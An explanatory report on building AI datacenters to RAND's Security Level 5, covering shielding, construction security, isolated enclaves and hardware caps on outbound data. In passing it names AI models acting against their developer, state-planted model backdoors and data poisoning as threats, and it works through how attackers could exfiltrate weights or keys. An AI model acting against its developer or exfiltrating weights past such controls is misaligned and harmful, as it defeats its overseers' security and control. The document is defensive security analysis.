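# Building AI datacenters to Security Level 5: what contractors, chip makers and governments must provide

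## What Security Level 5 asks for, and when a lab needs outsiders

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels of protection for AI models. RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, defined the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on how AI developers could protect their most capable models from theft. A system at SL5 could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level, and that anyone who tried would probably need help from the national security community.

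Security Level 5 (SL5) involves much that is well outside a software company's usual work, including shielded buildings, redesigned chips, vetted technicians and perhaps soldiers. An AI lab, meaning a company that develops frontier models, can build or buy some of this itself, but other parts exist only inside a chip maker or a government.

### Why thieves want the weights

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They are stored in enormous tables, which take up terabytes for the largest models. The weights are usually kept in datacenters, close to the accelerators (chips for AI computation, such as GPUs) that run the model. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the main effort to turn SL5 into a specification, noted in *Security*, a talk on datacenter security, that copies are sometimes also kept on researchers' own hardware.

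A model's weights contain the results of all the expensive work that went into it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the data and the engineers' accumulated techniques. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). The architecture, which is the layout of the network before training, is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them anyway. The thief can then use the model without restriction, because the developer's monitoring and account bans work only on the developer's servers. No one can recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which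 a leading model of its time leaked permanently, and pointed to press reports about Meta and Mistral.

Someone who steals a model's weights does not gain the ability to train the next model. That depends on research ideas, which are a separate target. Ideas are harder to guard because an engineer can simply remember an architecture, while weights are bulky and few people need to read them directly. This is partly why RAND concentrated on weights.

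### Five levels, five attackers

RAND defines each level by the attacker it should stop. From SL3 upward, it also specifies how many independent layers of security a lab needs, so that an attacker who breaks one still faces the others.

| Level | Attack that the system should stop | Who typically mounts it | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers firing at random | none set |
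| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs | none set |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacker groups, rich terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year | 4 |
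| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same leading states, on the handful of targets they care about most | 8 |

SL3 is meant to protect against gangs and employees, and SL4 against states. States have large stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor has not yet discovered. So from SL4 on, RAND does not trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and the defenses there have to be in the hardware.

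From SL4 to SL5, the attacker stays much the same but puts more effort into a single target. An agency that runs a hundred operations a year will usually move on from a difficult target, but at SL5 it assigns a dedicated team and develops tools for that target alone. RAND's benchmark for SL5 includes a network with no link to the outside world, hardware and software that come only from the lab itself or from extremely reliable suppliers, and protection equal to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. It also bars staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical system, because an attacker may have caused the breakdown to get such a device connected.

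RAND's list of SL5 defenses is best read as informed judgment, and there is a real possibility that it falls short. RAND interviewed 32 experts, scored 38 methods of attack by how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, and assigned defenses accordingly. Nobody tested the result by building an SL5 datacenter and attacking it. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND is also less confident about SL5 in its own wording. It says a system at the lower levels "can likely" thwart the attackers it is meant to stop, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

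*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the SL5 attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of anything public and a budget of up to $1 billion. The operation also draws on a state's infrastructure and on access the state has developed over decades. Very few states could spend $1 billion on a single company. For scale, RAND cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and an allegation that North Korea invests between $400 million and $800 million.

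Access developed over decades is probably the hardest part for a company to picture. RAND gives the example of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought and used to read the classified traffic of dozens of countries. A customer with flawless security on its own premises could still have had its messages read. In the Stuxnet operation against Iran's uranium plant at Natanz, according to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers set up several front companies and attacked five vendors to get one mechanic with a USB stick into the building.

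### The Task Force and its draft

RAND outlined what a lab would need for SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025, is trying to turn that outline into requirements that engineers can build to. A small core team leads a technical track of about 100 people from AI labs, government security and datacenter firms, and there is a second track for executives. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page at the Institute for Security and Technology, the group acknowledged that AI labs' best current practice does not reach SL5. It wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to turn it on within six months of deciding to.

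Its main product so far is the SL5 standard of March 2026, which covers five areas:

- **Network.** The machines that develop and run the protected models have no connection to outside networks.
- **Physical.** The buildings follow an adapted version of ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on how to build rooms for the most sensitive intelligence.
- **Machine.** The accelerators protect the model even if an attacker controls the computer that hosts them.
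- **Personnel.** Staff go through vetting and monitoring in five tiers.
- **Supply chain.** The lab checks hardware components and their makers, and also screens outside data, which can carry attacks of its own.

The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and it covers only requirements with long lead times, such as construction, chip procurement and building up specialist staff. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls. They state that SL5 needs many other controls, so a lab that followed only this draft would not yet have an SL5 datacenter. The acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), though being named does not imply endorsement. MATS, a research training program,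 describes the group as a security lab that is prototyping mock SL5 datacenters with frontier labs. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* lists the next version of the standard among the projects.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for a lab that is close to fully automated AI research, which affects how widely it applies. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. At that stage, they argue, a model earns more through research inside the lab than through sales to customers. Such a lab can put the model on a closed network and give up comparatively little. RAND had instead assumed that a commercial model must be available online, found this hard to reconcile with SL5, and called for more research on how to serve customers at that level.

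This seems a sensible solution, but it works only if the lab keeps that model off its ordinary servers. RAND lists stealing from an additional, less secure copy among the standard ways to get a model's weights. If customers can query the same model from a commercial datacenter, a thief will target the copy there, and the closed network will protect nothing except perhaps the lab's research. So a lab has to decide early which models to treat as "covered", the draft's term for models that the lab itself designates as needing SL5 protection.

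### Theft, sabotage and stolen ideas

RAND's report dealt only with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Its first author, Sella Nevo, later widened the scope in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to include malicious modification and sabotage. The SL5 standard also covers research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model.

How a lab must build depends on which threats it plans against. It may plan only against the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also against sabotage, stolen research ideas and AI models that act against their developer. According to Thiergart and colleagues, this choice determines which part of ICD 705 the lab must follow. They don't say which provisions apply to which threat, but much of this can be inferred from what the attacker has to do in each case.

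Someone stealing model weights has to move terabytes out of the building. A hard physical limit on outgoing data prevents that even if the thief has defeated every other defense, and soundproof walls add very little. Decryption keys need protection too, because they are tiny and unlock encrypted weights. RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak a whole model through stray electromagnetic signals, but researchers have used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. So even a lab that worries only about theft needs some shielding.

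Research ideas are small enough to leak through conversation, so a limit on outgoing data does little to protect them. Protection has to extend to offices, meeting rooms and everyone who knows the method. Soundproofing is worth its cost here, and more people need vetting, because many more people know the method than ever need direct access to the weights.

A saboteur may not need to get anything out of the datacenter. They can poison training data, alter a component, or attack the power and cooling. Nevo's example is a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model and saves it for wartime. The backdoor doesn't hurt the company's profits in the meantime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it. To protect against sabotage, the lab has to guard utilities that someone stealing weights would ignore. Thiergart and colleagues still list the isolation of shared power, cooling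 and fire suppression as an open question.

### When a lab needs an outsider

RAND wrote mainly about measures that AI developers could carry out themselves, and left government action out of scope. It therefore didn't settle which tasks a lab cannot do alone, no matter how much money and determination it has. A lab strictly needs an outsider for a task if at least one of four conditions holds.

*The law reserves the task for someone else.* Only a government can grant a security clearance. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the strongest network encryptors, which the NSA certifies as Type 1, are open only to the government and its contractors, as is the Trusted Foundry program, a government scheme for trustworthy chip suppliers. A lab could become a contractor, but the government would still decide whether to accept it.

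*The necessary knowledge is secret.* National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lab cannot practice defending against methods it doesn't know about. Nevo therefore proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA stage quarterly attacks on important AI systems, using state techniques that commercial testers cannot replicate. He also notes that the US government has previously declined to share some of its technology against hardware tampering.

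*Only another firm has the industrial capacity.* Accelerators are the obvious case. Their makers have to design the security features into the silicon before manufacture, because a lab cannot add them to finished chips. This is the least absolute of the conditions because it depends on the deadline. A sufficiently rich lab could in principle start its own chip business, but it could hardly do so in time for a datacenter it wants in 2028.

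A lab needs outsiders when the task is to judge the lab, because even an honest and competent lab cannot give an independent opinion of itself. Under the SL5 standard, a lab's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that its buildings comply. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Brundage and his co-authors (2026) see the same problem across the industry, where outsiders lack reliable ways to verify leading developers' claims about safety and security.

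Buying a service because it is cheaper or quicker meets none of these conditions. For instance, RAND's SL3 benchmark allows either the lab or a high-end security company to guard the datacenter, so a lab that hires the company could have employed the guards itself.

At SL5 the same guards become a difficult case. RAND includes both armed break-ins and military takeovers among the ways to reach a model's weights. Its example of the former is a datacenter in Chicago where intruders incapacitated the guard and took server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. More and better guards would deal with that, and a lab can hire them. But suppose the intruders are a state's special forces. RAND considers a takeover not too difficult for such an attacker, whose people train for much harder targets. What holds a state back is the enormous cost and the likely retaliation, and a company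 has no lawful means of retaliating against a state. Nor can it equip its guards like an army. On this reading the law reserves the task, and Nevo accordingly gives the physical security of his proposed SL5 facilities to the Department of Defense. (The arrangement presumes a friendly government. RAND's own example of a takeover is Myanmar in 2021, where the soldiers who broke into datacenters belonged to the country's own army.)

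Whether a lab needs the state's armed forces depends largely on what the raiders want. Raiders who want the weights need them in readable form. Thiergart and colleagues mention accelerators that erase sensitive data when someone tampers with them. With such chips and encrypted storage, guards would only have to delay the raiders until the keys are gone, which privately hired guards could plausibly do. Delay helps much less against raiders who want to wreck the datacenter, because they can do damage in whatever time they get. A lab that plans only against theft may therefore get by with its own guards, but one that also plans against sabotage by a foreign military needs the state's armed forces.

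## The building: shielding, entry and construction crews

An SL5 building has to keep intruders out and prevent signals from escaping. For both, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from ICD 705, the directive for the US government's intelligence rooms, or SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the practical details. It is a public document, and its topics range from the spacing of wall studs to the guarding of materials in transit. Most of it concerns rooms where people read, talk and work at computers. An AI datacenter is closer to a factory, so some of the rules are easy to apply there, while others hardly apply at all.

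### From the fence to the rack

A person walking toward the weights would pass a fence, a building with its own access controls, and a controlled area before reaching the wall of a Red Zone. The outer layers mostly serve to detect intruders early. They take up land and shape the floor plan, which is one reason the Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) advises involving security staff before the owner buys land or signs a lease.

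Every machine with a network path to protected information has to be inside a Red Zone. A Black Zone has no such path and can be in the same building, so a lab can leave the reception desk, chillers and backup generators there, along with the many people who service them, as long as nothing there connects to the protected network. If researchers log in to the SL5 network from an office in San Francisco, that office has to be a Red Zone too.

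The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a shell with no gaps. For the walls, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center suggests three layers of plasterboard on steel or wooden studs, with sealant at the top and bottom. They must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, passing through any raised floor or suspended ceiling in a computer room. If a wall also has to resist a break-in, the builder adds either half-inch plywood or steel mesh welded to the studs every six inches. Under the rules for sites abroad, either of these stronger walls counts as five minutes of protection against forced entry. A lab that wants more can build a vault with eight inches of reinforced concrete on every side. Any competent commercial builder could build all of these.

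Thiergart and colleagues are stricter than ICD 705 about windows. They ban them except where a safety code requires one, and that window must not open and must block both radio waves and the view. The ban makes little difference to a server hall, which rarely has windows, but it matters more for the researchers' offices. The draft also calls for soundproofing around every Red Zone, while the Center waives it for doors to areas where nobody may discuss secrets. A lab that worries mainly about stolen weights could plausibly use that waiver for its server halls and spend the money on its offices.

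Every entrance and exit has a mantrap, a small chamber between two interlocked doors, only one of which can open at a time. It checks more than one credential and has sensors to detect a second person slipping through. Staff go in pairs, and anyone below the highest vetting tier needs an escort. ICD 705 only recommends a vestibule where practical, mainly to block sight and sound. Datacenters must also let in hardware. The Center permits roll-up steel doors with bolts on both sides, and an SL5 site would presumably need two in sequence, with room between them for a rack and the crew moving it.

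Inside the shell, sensors cover every entry point and detect motion. Under the SL5 draft, guards must respond within 15 minutes if everything sensitive is in government-approved safes when the room is empty ("closed storage"), and within five minutes if it isn't ("open storage"). A running cluster holds weights in memory and on disks, outside any safe, so it presumably counts as open storage.

The draft omits a concession that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center makes inside the United States. If a site has outer layers of security, the center accepts a 15-minute response for open storage and also accepts the plain plasterboard wall. Every SL5 site is supposed to have outer layers, so a lab that went back to the original rules could end up with the weakest wall and slowest response they permit, and would depend entirely on security at the fence and lobby to raise the alarm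 in time. That may be reasonable for documents in an office tower, but the draft's five-minute rule looks right for the attacker assumed at SL5. In practice, that rule means having guards on site.

### Signals that leave without a cable

Electronic equipment gives off unintended signals. Switching currents emit radio waves, and a chip's power draw varies slightly with what it is computing, which leaves traces of the computation on the supply line. Nearby pipes and ducts can pick up a signal and carry it out of the building. A spy would probably use these signals to look for a decryption key. TEMPEST began as a classified American codename, and according to IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security* it now covers both the interception of such emissions and the standards for suppressing them.

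The remedies are mostly ordinary engineering. An Air Force document on SCIFs in the WBDG, an online library of building guidance, lists shielding, filters on cables, and distance between wires that carry secrets and wires or pipes that don't. Noise also helps by masking the data. A hall with thousands of accelerators running at once produces plenty of noise, but nobody should rely on this masking without measuring it.

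Thiergart and colleagues ask for two shields, one inside the other. The Red Zone's shell contains a conducting layer that stops radio waves, and the machines in a weight enclave also sit in shielded racks built to National Security Agency specification NSA 94-106. The supply line has dedicated power conditioning, which in practice means filters that let through the slow alternation of mains current and block the much faster variations that could reveal a computation.

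Engineers measure a shield in decibels. If a signal has power P_in inside the shield and P_out outside, the attenuation is

A = 10 × log10(P_in / P_out).

Shielding of 100 decibels cuts the power by a factor of ten billion, so one watt inside becomes a tenth of a billionth of a watt outside. Shielding of 60 decibels cuts it by a factor of only a million.

Distance makes these numbers easier to picture. In open space the power that a receiver picks up falls with the square of the distance, so cutting power by ten billion is like moving the spy 100,000 times farther away. An antenna that could pick up an unshielded machine from a kilometer off would have to come within a centimeter of a machine behind a 100-decibel shield, or within a meter at 60 decibels. (The square law breaks down at such short range, so this is only an illustration.)

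A US military handbook, *MIL-HDBK-232A*, gives 100 decibels or more as typical for shielding installed during construction, and about 60 for shielding added later. The gap is so large because the worst opening limits the whole shield. If one bad seam lets through a millionth of the power, the hall has only 60 decibels of shielding, however good the rest of the metal is.

The same problem affects the racks. According to the handbook, a shielded cabinet works when the equipment touches it metal to metal, blank panels cover the unused slots and the door is shut. The handbook calls for a warning that opening the door creates a hazard. Technicians in an AI datacenter often open racks to replace failed parts, and while a rack is open, the shell of the room is its only shield. This is a good argument for shielding both the room and the racks.

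Distance can also replace some of the shielding. The handbook says a site may control so much land that it needs none, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center likewise bases radio protection on how weak the signal is at the edge of the area the owner can inspect. Under the inverse-square law, moving the nearest possible listener from 10 meters away to a kilometer weakens the signal by 40 decibels, which equals the difference between a new shield and a retrofitted one. Large AI campuses have that much land. But a wide perimeter doesn't protect against a receiver that an insider hides near the hall, or against signals that travel along a pipe. Thiergart and colleagues require shielding regardless of distance, which seems right given how much effort the attacker they assume puts into getting inside.

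They have not settled how much shielding is needed, including whether racks need the full NSA specification or something weaker, which TEMPEST zone category a Red Zone belongs to, and whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The answers could easily change the bill more than any other choice about the building, because the shielded volume largely determines how much metal and how many filters and special doors the lab has to buy.

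### A shield around a hundred megawatts

Large AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts. If a single hall uses 100 megawatts, all of that power has to enter through the shield, and nearly all of it has to leave as heat.

All the current entering the shielded building has to pass through filters. A 100-megawatt load draws about 139,000 amperes at 415 volts, a common supply voltage for servers, but only about 4,200 amperes at 13,800 volts, so a designer would probably bring the line in at high voltage and put the last transformers inside the shield. The electricians who service those transformers would then be working in a Red Zone, with escorts.

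The two sets of advice also conflict directly on power. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants electricity to enter a SCIF at a single point, because each extra opening is another possible leak. The Security Industry Association wants a datacenter to have several independent utility feeds, so that one failure does not stop it. A designer can satisfy both by joining the feeds just outside the shield, but a failure at the joint would then cut all utility power. A lab that fears only theft may accept this risk, but one that also fears sabotage would do better to pay for two or more filtered entries, because the joint is an obvious target.

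Cooling water is harder to bring through the shield. Removing 100 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius requires pumping about 2,400 liters per second. At ordinary flow speeds, the supply and return pipes each need an opening of roughly one square meter. The water could instead pass its heat to a second loop at the boundary, but that loop would also have to cross the shield.

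A metal pipe can act as a filter, because radio waves too long to fit inside it die out within a few pipe widths. A 10-centimeter pipe full of air stops everything below about 1.8 gigahertz. Water shortens the waves about ninefold, so the same pipe full of water stops only frequencies below about 0.2 gigahertz, and signals at AI chips' clock rates, which are above 1 gigahertz, can pass through. Water also absorbs radio waves, so engineers can compensate with a longer metal pipe or a bundle of narrow tubes. The metal wall of the pipe can also conduct signals out of the room. To prevent this, the Center mentions grounding the pipe or inserting a short section that doesn't conduct.

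None of this looks impossible, but the rules were clearly written for smaller facilities. Under ICD 705, any air duct with an opening over 96 square inches (a square about 25 centimeters on a side) needs steel bars or a grille so that nobody can crawl through, plus a hatch for inspecting them. An office might have only a handful of such ducts. Pipes and cables that serve other rooms also can't cross a SCIF without special approval. Datacenter halls commonly share power and cooling, so that rule would shape the whole layout of a campus with both protected and ordinary halls.

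A lab replaces its accelerators every few years, often with ones that need more power and coolant per rack, whereas a SCIF can stay much the same for decades. Each new pipe or cable needs a new hole in the shield, and someone has to test the shield again afterward. ICD 705 lets builders install spare conduits for later expansion as long as they fill and cap them, so a lab can make many of these holes before the hall opens.

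Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, but that figure does not list shielding separately. *MIL-HDBK-232A* says only that shielding an entire facility may be quite expensive and may not be necessary. Nevo wants the US government to begin with a feasibility study that works out detailed construction requirements, and then to build small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch. The pilots would be a good place to measure the cost per square meter of a shielded, liquid-cooled hall.

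Official guidance on securing the building is at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published in July 2026 for NIST, the US standards institute, covers the computing environment of AI datacenters. It leaves the perimeter, the building, and the power and cooling controls to a related initiative, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. The agenda for a NIST workshop, also in July, included a session on construction, power and physical security (NIST, 2026).

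### When the builders work for the other side

All of this assumes that the builders follow the drawings. In 1979 Soviet workers began building a new American embassy in Moscow, and they cast much of the concrete away from the site, where no American could watch. American inspectors later found listening devices inside the structure, and in 1985 the United States stopped the work. It could not pull the devices out, because they were part of the building. After years of argument in Washington over whether to tear the whole building down, the government removed the top floors and had Americans with security clearances build new ones. The embassy opened in 2000.

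Even perfect guards and locks would not have protected the embassy. Congress responded with a 1987 law. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center notes that, under this law, nobody may start building a SCIF at an American diplomatic post until the State Department has certified the security of the construction.

Unlike the Moscow devices, a device in the wall of an AI datacenter could have its radio blocked if it sits inside the shield. It would then have to send its data out along a power line or a pipe, or store it until someone collects it. It could still deliver a key that way. A hostile builder might find it simpler to sabotage the shield, for example by leaving a badly joined seam behind a finished wall. A test on completion should catch a bad seam, but not one designed to come apart a year later.

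ICD 705 requires the site's security manager to write a construction security plan, and a government official to approve it, before anyone awards a contract. The plan also controls who may see the drawings. After that, the rules depend heavily on where the site is. The columns for sites abroad show the rules for those not under an ambassador's authority.

| | Inside the United States | Abroad, low or medium threat | Abroad, high or critical threat |
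|---|---|---|---|
| Closing up, sealing and painting walls | US companies, preferably with US citizens | US workers with a SECRET clearance | US workers with a TOP SECRET clearance |
| Trained technicians who watch uncleared workers | Only if the government official asks for them | From the start of work on the SCIF or its main utilities | From the start of work on neighboring areas too |
| Guards at the site | Optional | Mandatory | Mandatory, with cleared Americans in the most exposed cases |
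| Share of general materials that staff may pick at random without inspecting each item | Rule applies only abroad | Up to 35% | Up to 25% |

Random selection keeps a spy from knowing which bag of plaster the Americans will take, and so from tampering with it beforehand. When buying materials locally that can't be properly inspected, buyers choose among several suppliers without notice, take stock straight off the shelf and avoid returning to the same shop too often. Otherwise, such materials come from a secure source, either watched by a courier or in containers that reveal tampering. If the courier loses sight of a shipment, it can't be used in the SCIF.

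This works for plaster and tiles but badly for a datacenter's transformers, pumps and switchgear, which are made to order, months ahead, for a customer the factory knows by name. Factory-made wall sections and prefabricated rooms raise the Moscow problem again, because they are built out of the owner's sight. ICD 705 applies to them wherever the factory is, and the Center warns that makers' claims to sell rooms ready for accreditation may not be accurate. A lab that buys them needs its own inspectors at the factory.

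A lab that builds in Texas or Virginia would fall under the light rules in the first column, which are probably too light. They make sense if hostile intelligence services find it hard to place people on an American building site. But SL5 is meant to stop an attacker that can keep trying for years, and a datacenter site employs many people through layers of subcontractors. The rules for building abroad suggest a workable compromise. They let uncleared crews install the main utilities while trained technicians watch, but only cleared workers may close the walls. A lab in the US could similarly use ordinary crews for the earthworks and the outer building, and a small vetted crew for the shell of the Red Zone.

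A datacenter built outside the United States would need something close to the last column of the table, and therefore a government willing to clear the workers. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, forecasts that energy and permitting limits will push many AI datacenters outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable.

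### Who can build it, and whether it can wait

Private firms already sell nearly every part of this building. SCIF contractors build the shells, and companies sell shielded racks, such as those in ETM's *NATO TEMPEST 19" Rack Systems According to SDIP-27, SDIP-28 and SDIP-29 Standards*. West's *Beyond Firewalls*, written on behalf of a company that does such work, argues for shielding ordinary datacenters. These sales documents are evidence that suppliers exist, but little evidence that they could handle a 100-megawatt hall. Experience at that scale is likely to be the main shortage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that current datacenter standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions outside classified settings. The firms that build large datacenters have therefore had little reason to learn how to provide it.

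A private owner can hire these firms without the government's permission, but cannot get a SCIF that way. Adamo Security's *An overview of what's required for the construction of a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility*, a contractor's guide, lists a US government sponsor as one of two things a company must have. The sponsor vouches that the company needs access to classified information, and contributes to the design. Without a sponsor, a lab can still have a building with the same walls, doors and alarms, but it won't be accredited. The draft of SL5 calls for this kind of unaccredited building, signed off by the lab's own security chief.

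A lab without a government sponsor would lack some of the government's knowledge. In a SCIF project, a government TEMPEST specialist reviews the plans and uses classified threat lists to decide which countermeasures the site needs. A private owner has to guess or shield everything. The lab may also be unable to buy some equipment. According to an older paper at SANS, a security training company, the US emission requirements were in a classified document, and only the government and approved contractors could buy the most secure class of devices, though the scheme may have changed since. The shielding itself is easier, because copies of NSA 94-106 are public and any laboratory with the right antennas can measure how much a wall attenuates signals. The lab can therefore probably build a very good shield, but it won't know whether the shield is good enough for the attacks that the government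 keeps secret.

Shielding a finished hall is much harder than shielding a new one. The owner would have to move out the racks, lay metal under the floor and above the ceiling, and rework every pipe, duct and cable that crosses the boundary. Going by *MIL-HDBK-232A*, this would probably provide about 60 decibels of attenuation. Shielded racks might provide the remaining 40. In the ideal case the attenuation of nested shields adds up, so the walls and racks together would match the 100 decibels of a new building, as long as the rack doors are shut and no cable bypasses both layers. The open question about a weaker specification for racks therefore matters most to labs that already have their halls.

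An ordinary hall was built without a construction security plan, so nobody can be certain what is in its walls, and adding metal shielding does not solve that problem. When the US government extends a SCIF abroad into space it has not controlled, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center calls for "maximum demolition" of the space and a sweep for hidden devices. For a finished datacenter, this would mean gutting the hall, which could hardly be done in the six months in which the SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5.

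IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting it, and sometimes the only option. A lab that isn't ready to pay for a full shield could still include the parts that are hardest to add later, such as a conducting layer under the floor slab, and run its pipes and cables through the wall at a few shared points. It could also keep a record of everyone who worked on the shell, which costs very little while the crew is still on site.

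## The network: isolated enclaves and limited outbound traffic

Even a well-shielded datacenter has to let people use the models inside it. An ordinary datacenter does this over the internet, which also gives thieves a way in. Thiergart and colleagues remove that route by cutting the SL5 network off from every outside network. The SL5 network can still cover several sites, as long as encrypted links join them.

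Outside data still has to get in. It arrives in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, and stays there until it passes screening.

### Inside a weight enclave

The SL5 network contains one or more weight enclaves, each in a single building. An enclave holds the machines that work directly with a covered model's weights, for instance to train the model, run it, or let researchers study its internal workings. Less sensitive models stay outside the enclaves. A researcher elsewhere on the SL5 network can query the covered model, much as a customer does today, but can't open the files that contain the weights.

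Machines in the enclave run only software the lab has approved. Staff test each program and then sign it cryptographically, attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that stops matching if anyone alters the program. Attackers may try to steal the signing key, since it would let them approve hostile software. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorize sensitive operations on covered models and their keys, and signing seems an obvious place to apply that rule.

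They also ban interactive coding in the enclave. Machine learning researchers like to type a few lines, look at the result and type a few more, and those who study a model's internals do this often. In an enclave they would have to write the whole experiment in advance and wait for someone to test and sign it. They could try it on a less sensitive model first, but the delay would probably still be one of the most unpopular parts of SL5.

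The rest of the SL5 network is more permissive. A covered model that does AI research will write and run a lot of code that no human has fully reviewed. This code runs outside the enclave, on physical or virtual machines with few privileges. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares hardware with others, so only software separates them. Software-based isolation failed at more than one AI lab in 2026, which is a good reason to run this code on separate physical machines.

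### A hardware cap on outbound data

The enclave has to let the model's answers out, and an intruder could hide pieces of the weights among them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore limit, in hardware, how much data can leave the enclave each second. If the weights take up S bytes and the boundary lets out at most R bytes per second, the fastest possible theft across that boundary takes

T = S / R.

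Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, so S is 1 terabyte. At 1 kilobyte per second, the theft takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At 4 megabytes per second, it takes about three days. A token of English text is roughly four bytes long, so 4 megabytes per second is about a million output tokens per second. The table gives two more cases and the number of replies the model could write at once at 50 tokens per second each.

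| Outbound limit | Output tokens per second | Replies at once | Time to leak 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobyte per second | 250 | 5 | 32 years |
| 32 kilobytes per second | 8,000 | 160 | 1 year |
| 1 megabyte per second | 250,000 | 5,000 | 12 days |
| 4 megabytes per second | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 3 days |

These figures are illustrative. The SL5 draft sets no threshold and leaves each lab to work one out from its model's size and the attackers it expects.

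Most defenses against data theft depend on someone noticing the theft. The Foundation for American Innovation counts sophisticated insiders among the threats to AI datacenters, and an insider may know how to avoid the alarms. A hardware cap on outbound traffic works even if nobody notices anything. Attackers who control every computer in the enclave and have evaded every alarm still can't send data faster than the cap allows. If they use all of the capacity, the model's real answers will stop arriving and somebody will ask why. If they use only a tenth of it to stay hidden, the theft will take ten times as long, which is 320 years under a cap of 1 kilobyte per second.

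A cap is also simpler than inspection because it works without anyone interpreting the data. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, draws this distinction for the related purpose of checking what a cluster of chips is doing. Limits on the connections between chips involve only the amount and rate of traffic, while network taps usually collect the content.

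The limiter's speed must be fixed in its circuitry, since an intruder could change a software setting. The device could be about as simple as an old serial cable, which carries just under 1 kilobyte per second when run at 9,600 bits per second, a common speed for computer terminals in the 1980s. A lab's own engineers could plausibly design such a device and inspect every part of it, so the cap is one of the few SL5 measures for which a lab needs almost no outside help.

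### What gets past the cap

A lab should do this calculation for the smallest version of the model that is worth stealing. Developers often store weights less precisely to save memory, and at half a byte per weight the 32 years become 16. Smaller models also need tighter limits. Even at 5 kilobits per second, which is slower than any rate in the table, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take only about three and a half years to copy out, roughly a tenth of the 32 years.

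Thiergart and colleagues allow a lab to have several enclaves at different sites. If ten enclaves hold the same model, a thief who has broken into all of them could take a different tenth of the weights from each. At 1 kilobyte per second per enclave, the thief would have the whole model in a little over three years. So the lab has to limit the combined outbound rate of all enclaves that hold the same model.

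No practical cap on outbound traffic can protect a secret that is very small. At 1 kilobyte per second, a 32-byte encryption key gets out in about a thirtieth of a second, and a description of a research idea in a few seconds at most. The model's answers are also worth stealing, because a rival can train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. At 250 tokens per second, an enclave produces nearly eight billion tokens a year. These go only to the SL5 network, so a thief would still have to get them out of that network. But a lab can't solve this problem by slowing the answers down much further. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, still lists an interface that resists extraction as a suggested project.

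The cap also has to cover every network connection out of the datacenter. Administrators usually manage the machines over a separate network, and weights could leave through that one as well as the main one, so capping only the main network would be pointless. Data could also leave without passing through the cables. Searching people for hidden drives at the door addresses part of that risk, and shielding addresses another part.

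### Research fits under the cap, public service doesn't

Twenty thousand simultaneous replies would be a modest load for a popular chatbot, but an outbound traffic cap high enough to allow them would also let an attacker copy out the weights in three days. A lab that serves the public from an enclave would therefore have to set the cap too high to protect the weights. Serving a few hundred researchers is much more realistic, which is the main technical reason SL5 suits a lab that keeps its best model for its own research.

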